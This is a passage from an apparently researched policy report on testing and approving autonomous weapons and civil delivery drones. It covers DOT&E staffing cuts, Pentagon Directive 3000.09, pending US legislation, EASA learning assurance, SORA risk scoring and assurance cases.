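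Live trials expose the whole drone to real-world conditions such as dust, vibration and confused operators. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes three kinds of US weapons test. Contractors and the government use developmental tests to find design problems. The government then runs operational tests to see how well the weapon works in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests to see how much damage it can cause or survive. Operational tests normally come before full production, but fixing a fault is already expensive by the time they take place.

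Even a realistic trial leaves out much of what happens in war. Testers know where the targets are, operators know someone is watching them, and the mock enemy uses only tricks the testers have thought of. Trials work best when the people playing the enemy are free to look for weaknesses and the operators don't know the plan.

Monitored early use means sending a few drones on real missions and collecting detailed records. It can reveal conditions that nobody planned for, as Amazon's flights in dusty Phoenix did. DOT&E wants to use records from early versions of weapons and to build diagnostic tools into their software. However, people near these missions bear the risk of whatever the tests missed. A delivery company can inspect a bad landing the same afternoon, but the records from an attack drone may be poor because the explosion destroys the drone and may make it impossible to check what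 the target was.

### When a change voids earlier results

A test result applies to the version that the testers flew. It carries over to a later version only if engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the tested behaviour. A new paint colour probably meets this condition, but the update that led to the Amazon crashes in Oregon did not, because it changed how the drone measured its height.

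| Change | Earlier results that no longer apply | Results that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained recognition model | Accuracy, confidence scores and alarm thresholds | Motor and battery tests |
| New camera or lens | Anything that depends on its pictures | Tests of the radio link |
| New altimeter software | Landings, and target positions calculated from height | Recognition tests on recorded pictures |
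| New region or season | Accuracy and failure rates in the old conditions, as a guide to the new ones | Hardware tests, if temperature and wind are within the tested limits |

Retraining a neural network can change its answer to any picture, including pictures unrelated to the reason for the update. Suppose the old model got 50 of 1,000 test pictures wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong. The new model is better on average, but 25 of its 40 mistakes may be on pictures the old model got right. If those 25 all show ambulances, the update has made the drone more dangerous. Engineers therefore need to compare the two models' answers picture by picture.

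Small tests may not show which version is better. If the old model finds 80 of 100 trucks and the new one finds 86 of another 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −4 to +16 percentage points. With 1,000 trucks for each model and the same percentages, it runs from about 3 to 9 points. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommend reporting such intervals because a test can miss a difference if it is too small.

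Frequent updates make it impossible to repeat every live trial. A team that flies 20 trials a day needs 150 days to fly 3,000. If it updates the software every two weeks, it can fly only 280 trials of each version, enough to bound the failure rate at about 1 percent. A practical compromise is to rerun recorded and simulated tests after every update, then focus live flights on whatever the update could have affected.

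Engineers can test a new recognition model on recorded video by comparing its labels with the correct ones. But if new software would have steered the drone left where it originally turned right, the recording can't show what the drone would have seen next. Finding that out requires a simulator or another flight.

### The Pentagon's test office since 2025

In the United States, checking that tests are adequate is largely the job of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational and live-fire testing of major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. Its latest annual report covers the Army's air-launched drones and the Navy's MQ-25, a carrier-based drone.

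In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number had recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published in June. The audit also shows that the number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266.

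The staff cuts explain only part of this drop. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) lists other reasons GAO found, including completed tests, cancelled programmes and mergers. Even with fewer programmes, the office went from about two for each authorised civilian post to nearly four.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk that weapons with undocumented shortfalls would reach troops. They said one gap in their expertise was electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The office also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. When work stopped on a support contract, staff lost access to test data for about two months.

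GAO's audit covers weapons in general, so it gives no direct evidence about target recognition software. The warning of greater risk comes from employees who had lost colleagues to the cuts and may have had reason to oppose them. Military Times notes that the audit does not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. This is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers is less likely to find such problems.

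Hegseth's order projected savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025, he said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument has some merit, since soldiers can't use a weapon that is still in testing. GAO reported in December 2025 that major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first version.

But in the same report, GAO recommended speeding up testing by involving testers from the start, testing repeatedly during development, asking users for feedback, and using digital twins, which are computer models of a particular weapon. GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for the two buying routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations but had not yet addressed any of them, according to an August letter published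 by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The Pentagon therefore cut the office's staff before adopting methods that might have let a smaller staff do the job.

As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on the "middle tier" route, which lets the armed services skip some of the usual buying steps. Its staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was using the route more often and that some projects had entered it with technology that was not ready.

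The office's findings are also harder to obtain. By 31 July 2026, it had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together a detailed picture of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That risk is real, though many of the reports had been public for years and adversaries may already have copies. The watchdog group POGO has preserved documents from the site and argues that the law requires the Pentagon to publish such reports. Without new public reports, outside researchers will find it harder to tell which problems testers found and whether anyone fixed them.

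Congress has resisted some of the changes. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. A House Armed Services Committee bill for 2027 includes a section on a test data repository, which might prevent another two-month loss of access.

The office plans to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to collect useful data earlier. This could produce more evidence from each flight. But contractors have an interest in choosing conditions that suit their products, so the office will need enough staff to check how they chose them.

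### The "known unknowns" argument

Even a fully staffed test office would face the problem Holland Michel described in the 2021 UN report *Known Unknowns*. The report's central argument has four steps.

1. Developers train and test autonomous systems on a limited amount of data.
2. Conflict produces conditions that those data do not contain.
3. Tests cannot predict what a system will do in such conditions.
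4. Some failures are therefore inevitable, and nobody can foresee them.

A few thousand independent trials can bound a drone's failure rate, even if the world contains billions of possible scenes, as long as the trials are a fair sample of the scenes the drone will meet. Limited data becomes a serious problem if war produces scenes that the trials don't represent. This is very plausible, because seasons change, armies introduce new equipment, and an enemy deliberately looks for what the developers missed.

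Testers can sometimes estimate how often a drone will encounter kinds of object that were absent from its tests. The Good–Turing estimate does this by counting the kinds that appeared exactly once. If a drone has examined 1,000 vehicles at random in a region, and 30 kinds appeared only once, then about 3 percent (30 in 1,000) of future vehicles will be of kinds not in that sample. The estimate can't show what those vehicles will look like, and it fails if the enemy brings in new vehicles or the drone moves elsewhere.

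Tests can provide some information about behaviour in new conditions. In the radar experiments on new viewing angles, accuracy fell steadily as the angle moved further from the one used in training, so a tester could reasonably expect poor accuracy at a steep angle that nobody had tried. But such predictions work only for conditions that the testers thought to vary, and only between or near the values they tried.

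Popular Science gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for people, an error that might never appear in testing. If tests did reveal it, soldiers would know to watch for it. Otherwise they would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

In a statement from UNIDIR (2021), which published the report, Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Even rare failures become likely over enough missions. If unfamiliar conditions cause a failure on only one mission in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 20,000 missions is 86 percent. The same is true of artillery shells, and Holland Michel accepts that all complex weapons fail. Autonomous weapons differ in the range of possible failures. A faulty shell usually lands somewhere near its line of fire, but a drone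 with faulty recognition could attack almost anything within its search area.

Engineers can foresee some types of failure even though they can't foresee each individual failure. They might not predict that a drone will mistake a particular farm trailer for a rocket launcher, but they can predict that it will mistake some civilian vehicles for military ones. They can then limit the damage, for example by keeping the drone away from villages. The argument that failures are unforeseeable therefore shows that some will escape testing, but not how many, so it can't settle whether autonomous weapons would make more mistakes than soldiers.

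### Narrow domains, monitors and field data

One response to the limits of testing is to use autonomous weapons only where little can vary. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that automatic air defence guns such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer autonomous weapons. One reason is that their fixed position restricts where they operate. Deng gives the example of Israel's Guardium ground vehicle, which operates autonomously only along the well-mapped border with Gaza.

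A narrow operating domain also requires fewer trials. Reducing the number of conditions from 20 to three cuts the trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 in each condition from about 60,000 to 9,000. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) says that whether an autonomous weapon can reliably obey the laws of war may depend on its surroundings, its set of targets and how long it operates autonomously, which suggests restricting these three factors.

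This reply is convincing for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea, but less so for a drone that searches a town. Surprises can occur even in a narrow task, as in 2003, when Patriot batteries had a limited set of targets and still mistook a Tornado jet for a missile. A limit also helps only if the drone can detect when it has crossed that limit, which is easy for a height limit but hard for a rule such as "no unfamiliar vehicles".

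Runtime monitors can sometimes detect an unexpected failure and cancel the attack. If a monitor catches 80 percent of the errors caused by unfamiliar scenes, it reduces the number that go undetected fivefold. But the errors it misses, such as an ambulance labelled as a truck, may also be the hardest for an operator to notice. Testers also have to estimate the detection rate from unfamiliar scenes they chose, so it could be wrong for scenes that nobody imagined.

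Records from the field can help make repeated failures rarer, but they arrive too late for the people harmed by the first one. After a drone mistakes radiators for people, engineers can add such pictures to the training and test data if someone notices the mistake, sends back the recording and labels it correctly. Deng cites a 2020 survey in which only 13 percent of active-duty US military personnel said that their agency had systems for labelling data effectively. Armies may have improved since then, but jamming and the destruction of drones still prevent many recordings from getting back.

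## Approval of autonomous weapons and certification of civil drones

After a drone is tested, the results must be judged good enough before it can be used. Armed forces make this decision for their own weapons and call it approval. For civil aircraft, an aviation authority such as the FAA decides. Certification is the authority's formal finding that an aircraft, a piece of equipment or a company meets published requirements.

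Three questions help compare approval and certification systems: who decides, on what evidence, and what changes reopen the decision. The last question is easy to overlook but important, since the Amazon drone crashes in Oregon followed a software update.

### The Pentagon's two reviews

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before troops use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for development and the under secretary for acquisition for fielding. All four are independent of the project team, but they work for the department that wants to buy the weapon.

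Before development, the officials check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", keeps attacks within a set time and area, and accounts for risks to bystanders. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and a final legal review. To guard against distribution shift, someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings and input data that could make it fail.

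The directive's testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, whichever acquisition pathway the project uses. Testers must use realistic conditions, include an adversary who adapts, and analyse unexpected behaviour. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires the services to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable for each weapon. The British telemetry project, by contrast, proposed a maximum rate for each level of danger. A fixed limit would suit weapons less well, because the harm from one mistake depends heavily on where it happens. Without any limit, however, it is hard to judge how many trials are enough.

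A drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review, unless it also has a mode in which it selects targets itself. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones are also exempt if they attack objects rather than people.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially". If engineers retrain a recognition model every two weeks, each update may look too minor to trigger a review, even though after a year the model is 26 versions removed from the approved one.

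Testers must also examine any new "operating state" of the system. Retraining a drone whose states are searching, tracking and attacking adds no fourth state, but it can change which vehicles the drone goes from tracking to attacking. The directive separately requires tests to confirm that software changes have not degraded critical safety features. That rule would cover the retrained model only if engineers count vehicle recognition as a safety feature.

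The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only that review, so the testing rules and the services' separate duty to conduct a legal review still apply.

Outsiders can't check how well the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons work. A spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

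### The order to update the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline for updating the directive. Just Security was still discussing what the update should contain on 24 July. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November about a planned headquarters for the military's drone efforts and does not mention a revised directive. This is only weak evidence that the directive had not been revised, since the memo was one page long and had a different purpose. It is also unclear what any updated version requires of testers, so the 2023 rules are the best available guide.

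The memorandum orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", without specifying which barriers those are, but it also requires rigorous testing. It gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI in national security.

Its definitions are hard to meet. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, where test results are least informative. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A drone with no radio link can meet that definition in flight only if an automatic fallback counts as a correction.

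The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent a supplier from quietly installing an update like Amazon's, but the government would still have to find out what the update does.

### The Coons–Reed bill and the Gallego letter

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would put much of the directive into law, which only Congress can change.

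| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides | Three senior officials each time | The under secretary for research, who must consult the vice chairman before fielding |
| How long a decision lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years, including for substantially similar variants |
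| Who is responsible for testing | Mainly the service that owns the weapon | The director of the test office, DOT&E |

The bill is stricter than the directive because its three-year limit would require a new review of a drone whose small updates had added up. It is looser because one official would decide instead of three, and because it exempts any operator-supervised weapon that attacks objects to stop an urgent or mass attack, whereas the directive's exemption covers only local defence.

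Another exemption covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. After a review, the defense secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would also have to notify the congressional defense committees, any of which could object within 30 days. Testers would have to compare both kinds of weapon in the same conditions to support the secretary's finding.

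The bill would make DOT&E's director responsible for testing every weapon it covers, including those outside the office's current oversight. The office has already lost more than half its civilian staff. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. With so few people, the director would probably have to rely on tests designed by the services.

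On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added language largely based on the bill to its draft of the 2027 defence act. According to Liang, the draft also requires weapons to record how they selected targets, and creates a repository of failures and near misses. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians.

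Congress had not finished the act by 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language that day, while Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version. The autonomous weapons provisions may not have survived the negotiations, despite the committee's approval in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on a test data repository and on the availability of DOT&E's annual reports, which the office removed from its website this year.

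Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the rushed update a week after Trump ordered it. In a 12 June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States could also lose the use of bases or airspace in an allied country after an accident there, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. This is a good reason to test the system against deliberate attempts to deceive it.

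In a letter, Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, what it knew about adversaries' plans to exploit such incidents, and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June, but the letter has no legal force, and it is unclear whether he received them.

### Faster fielding and independent testing

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for moving faster. They say Russia is learning from every attack by its autonomous drones, and that the United States can't match this by deliberating. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," they write. But they also want the directive to cover more, including software that assigns targets to many weapons at once, and call for thorough evaluation of how such software fails.

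The experiments they recommend running on US training ranges don't require weaker approval rules, because the directive's fielding review applies to operational use, not to tests, exercises or experiments. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, also said in 2023 that it doesn't cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. An army can therefore learn a great deal about a drone before it needs permission to use it in battle, although range experiments can't reproduce everything Russia learns in combat.

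Hegseth has gone further for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use them as a "risk of inaction". Delay can be deadly. The Army had refused Tower 22 both a better radar and a system to shoot drones down before the attack that killed three soldiers there.

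Haste can also cause harm, as when the military shot down a border agency drone with a laser near El Paso. If officials must report every refusal but not every mistaken shot, they will have a reason to approve doubtful requests. The repository of failures in the Senate draft would help correct this imbalance.

Speed matters most in defence against incoming drones, where the directive already exempts many supervised weapons from senior review. It matters least for a drone that searches for targets among civilians, where a mistake is most likely to kill bystanders. It is hard to judge whether senior reviews cause much delay, because the Pentagon doesn't discuss individual cases. If the main cause of delay is a shortage of testers, hiring more would speed up fielding without lowering the standard.

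### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its own directives require similar reviews.

Reviewers ask, among other things, whether an army can aim the weapon at a specific military target. For a drone that picks its own targets, the answer depends on its error rate where the army plans to use it. A detector that is precise where targets are common can raise mostly false alarms where they are rare. Reviewers could reasonably permit such a drone on a stretch of front line emptied of civilians and prohibit it in a town. An army can still use a permitted weapon in an unlawful attack, because whether an attack meets the rules of distinction and proportionality depends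 on the facts at the time.

Each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets no test standards and creates no outside body to check the result, and a state need not publish its conclusions. The article binds Russia, but it gives outsiders no way to find out whether Russian lawyers examined the drones that Ukraine found in Zaporizhzhia.

The article is also vague about when a modified weapon needs another review. It applies to a "new" weapon, and lawyers generally accept that a major modification can make a weapon new. It is less clear whether retraining a drone's recognition model counts, since the drone looks the same but may attack different things. A sensible rule would be to repeat the review whenever the tests it relied on no longer apply.

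The United Kingdom, a party to the treaty, also has a general policy for military AI, JSP 936, whose main part the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. The policy covers AI throughout defence, including software that only advises people, so it applies to a program that recommends targets even if a human makes every decision to fire. Teams must assess their system's risks, refer riskier projects to more senior officials, and keep checking the system after it enters service. These duties apply in addition to the Article 36 review.

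The British policy covers more software than the US directive, which bases the need for senior review on whether a weapon selects its own targets. But because the British policy covers both office software and weapons, it has to leave many details to the people applying it.

### Why ordinary software rules don't fit learned models

Civil aviation has decades of experience in approving software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers write down what the program must do, break each requirement into smaller ones, and link every piece of code to the requirement it fulfils. They also link each requirement to tests. They must remove any code that fulfils no requirement, because nobody can explain what it is for.

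Suppose a requirement states that a drone must stop its propellers only if its landing switch is pressed and its measured height is below 0.3 metres. An inspector can find the line of code that does this. Three tests are enough to show that each condition matters:

| Switch pressed | Height below 0.3 m | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stop |
| No | Yes | Keep turning |
| Yes | No | Keep turning |

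The standard requires these tests for software whose failure could destroy an airliner, and less evidence for less critical software. The tests show that the code follows the requirement, but they would not reveal that a height sensor is wrong.

A neural network that recognises people has no such line of code. It may have 3 million adjustable numbers, called weights, and its output for any picture depends on nearly all of them. Nobody can identify which weights make it recognise a child in a red coat. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies and adds the numbers, but that code is the same whether the network was trained well or badly.

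Measuring how much of a neural network's code the tests have run doesn't show how the network will handle new pictures. A typical network performs the same operations on every picture, so testing it on a single photograph can run almost all of its code.

It is also difficult to specify fully what a network must detect. An engineer can require it to detect every person in the landing area, but no engineer can list all the ways a person may look from above. In practice, the training images take the place of the missing details. If they show nobody under an umbrella, there is in effect no requirement to detect people under umbrellas.

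### European proposals for learned software

EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, is to examine the data and the training process as closely as inspectors now examine code. The agency set out this approach in a concept paper whose second edition appeared in March 2024. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness for public comment.

The process starts with a written description of the operating domain. Developers then set requirements for the data, train the model, test it on data not used in training, and check that it still behaves correctly on the aircraft's own computer. They must be able to trace the data to its source and show that the labels are accurate.

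EASA also distinguishes complete data from representative data. Suppose a drone must work in four kinds of weather, at three heights and over five kinds of ground, which gives 60 combinations. A set of 60,000 pictures is incomplete if none shows snow on grass from the greatest height. A set with 1,000 pictures of every combination is complete, but it does not represent a place where 70 percent of flights are in clear weather. Testers need complete data to find weaknesses and representative data to estimate how often the drone will fail.

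EASA's proposals focus on systems that assist people or work alongside them. They give much less guidance on systems that act without human supervision, and they exclude models that continue to learn in flight. They would therefore not cover many autonomous drones. Starting with systems that involve people is cautious, since a pilot can sometimes catch the software's mistakes.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It describes how a company can organise its development work and document it for a regulator. The standard was still a draft in 2025. Before a company can use the published version to gain approval, regulators must accept it as a way to meet their rules, and the company must show that it followed the standard.

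Neither effort accounts for conditions that nobody thought to include. A developer could fill all 60 combinations and still omit dust. But an inspector with a written list can at least ask why dust is missing, which is much harder with only an accuracy score.

### Approving the flight

For many civil drones, regulators examine the planned flight more closely than the aircraft, because a drone that could kill someone in a crowded square may be harmless over an empty field. The usual method for assessing this risk in Europe is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of regulators developed.

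The operator first scores the danger to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Under version 2.5, a drone 2 metres across flying at 20 metres per second over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre scores 6. The operator can lower the score, for example by fitting a reliable parachute or flying when few people are outdoors. The operator then rates the chance of meeting another aircraft, from a to d.

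The ground score and air rating together give an assurance level from I to VI. A flight with a ground score of 6 and an air rating of b is at level V. If precautions lower the ground score to 4, the level drops to III. Higher levels require stronger evidence. The operator's own declaration is often enough for a low-risk flight, but an independent body may have to check the operator's claim for a high-risk one.

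National aviation authorities make the final decision, and an operator who wants to fly outside the approved conditions must apply again. SORA mainly addresses the risk of drones going out of control. It is less useful for assessing a drone that flies correctly but lowers a package onto a child because its camera failed to recognise the child.

Approving each flight separately doesn't keep drones apart. European rules for U-space, which have applied since January 2023, let a country designate areas where drones must use certified traffic services. These services identify drones, warn operators of restricted areas, approve flight plans and report nearby traffic. The rules have no effect until a country designates an area, and few countries did so in the first two years.

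The FAA proposed comparable US rules in August 2025. Part 108 would cover routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which at the time mostly needed individual waivers or exemptions. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met FAA-accepted standards instead of seeking full aircraft certification. Part 146 would certify the companies that provide traffic data. A final rule may differ.

| Rule or standard | Who decides | Main evidence | Latest confirmed step |
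|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI proposals | EASA | Data, training and test records | Formal proposal, November 2025 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Regulators that accept it | Development records | Draft, 2025 |
| SORA 2.5 | National authorities | Risk assessment of the flight | Adopted by EASA in 2025 |
| U-space | States, national authorities and EASA | Airspace assessment and audits of service providers | Applied since January 2023 |
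| US Parts 108 and 146 | FAA | Manufacturers' declarations and audits of data services | Proposal, August 2025 |

The US proposal would make approval much faster, but it relies on manufacturers to find their own mistakes. In most places, drones would have to detect and avoid only aircraft that broadcast their position. If a helicopter's transmitter failed, its pilot would have to spot the drone, and small drones are hard to see.

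### An assurance case for one component

A company can combine all this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British defence contracts have long required a version called a safety case. The argument starts with a precise claim, then lists what must be true for the claim to hold and the evidence for each condition.

A company's delivery drone might use a camera to check for people before lowering a package. The company might claim that, in daylight and dry weather over suburban gardens, the detector misses a person in at most 1 of every 1,000 drops when someone is in the drop area.

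| What must be true | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The drone drops packages only in the stated conditions | Test flights in which it refused to drop in rain and at dusk | Glare from a low sun on a dry day |
| The test pictures cover those conditions | A count of pictures for each surface, season and lighting condition | Children lying in long grass |
| The detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | 3,000 independent scenes with a person, and no misses | The volunteers mostly stood in plain view |
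| The drone runs the model that the team tested | Identical answers to 10,000 stored pictures on the drone's computer | The computer may slow down in summer heat |
| No change escapes new tests | A lock that blocks unapproved software | A supplier may alter the camera without notice |

The right-hand column is the most useful because it shows a reviewer what to check next. For example, if the volunteers all stood, the reviewer can ask for tests with people who are sitting, lying down or half hidden.

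Confidence in the whole argument is lower than confidence in any part. If the company is 95 percent sure of each of the table's five rows, the probability that all five hold could be as low as 75 percent, because the chances of error could add up to 25 percent. Nobody can put a reliable number on a claim such as "the test pictures cover those conditions", so the calculation is mainly a warning against treating five good answers as proof.

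A detector that meets its claimed miss rate may still not be safe enough. Suppose a delivery fleet makes 10,000 drops a day and someone is in the drop area on 2 percent of them. With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the fleet overlooks a person about once every five days. If one in ten of these misses causes an injury, someone gets hurt about every 50 days. A regulator might therefore require a better detector, or a slower drop that gives people time to move away.

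A badly written assurance case can make a weak system look safe. The people who write assurance cases usually work for the company seeking approval, and they may collect evidence that the system is safe without looking for evidence that it isn't. An independent reviewer should be free to choose new test scenes as well as read the document.

### Which civil methods would work for weapons

A written operating domain would work for weapons with few changes. An army can list the places, seasons and kinds of target for which it has tested a drone, and keep the list secret. Data requirements are harder to meet, because armies have few pictures of new enemy vehicles, but it is still useful to record what is missing. If the army's image library has 5,000 pictures of tanks and none of ambulances, the commander has a good reason to keep the drone away from roads that ambulances use.

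SORA's principle that riskier flights need stronger evidence also makes sense for weapons. A drone that attacks vehicles on a front line emptied of civilians needs less evidence than one that searches a town. But SORA's scores would not transfer, because they estimate the harm from a falling drone, not from an explosive that software has aimed at the wrong object.

Secrecy need not prevent independent inspection of autonomous weapons. Aircraft manufacturers also keep their software confidential, but they let regulators inspect it. People with security clearances who don't answer to a weapon's project manager could inspect it in the same way. Secrecy does more to limit what the public can learn from failures. US investigators published the cause of the Amazon crashes in Oregon, so other drone companies could check their own height sensors, but the public still doesn't know why Kuwait shot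 down three F-15Es. A classified repository would let the armed services learn from each other's failures, but it would exclude outside researchers and, in many cases, allies.

Failure rates from civil drones are a poor guide to failures in combat because an enemy, unlike the weather, looks for weaknesses. A weapon's assurance case needs evidence from testers who try to deceive the drone, and an expiry date based on how fast the enemy changes its methods. The three-year period in the Coons–Reed bill is very long if the enemy changes its camouflage every week.

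A drone that is needed urgently can still be tested first. About two weeks of independent trials without a failure can show that the failure rate is probably below about 1 percent in the conditions tested. Officials could then approve the drone for 60 days, in one area and against a short list of targets, while testing continues. This would be faster than a full review, and the time limit would prevent an emergency approval from becoming permanent by default.

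A component may need a different argument when it moves from a civil drone to a weapon. Suppose an army uses the delivery company's person detector to call off attacks when civilians are near a target. The company's 3,000 scenes came from gardens, so the army would need new ones with rubble, smoke and people in uniform. The enemy could also place shop mannequins beside a rocket launcher to trigger the detector. If the army then trains the detector to ignore people who stand still, it may stop recognising civilians who are too frightened to move.
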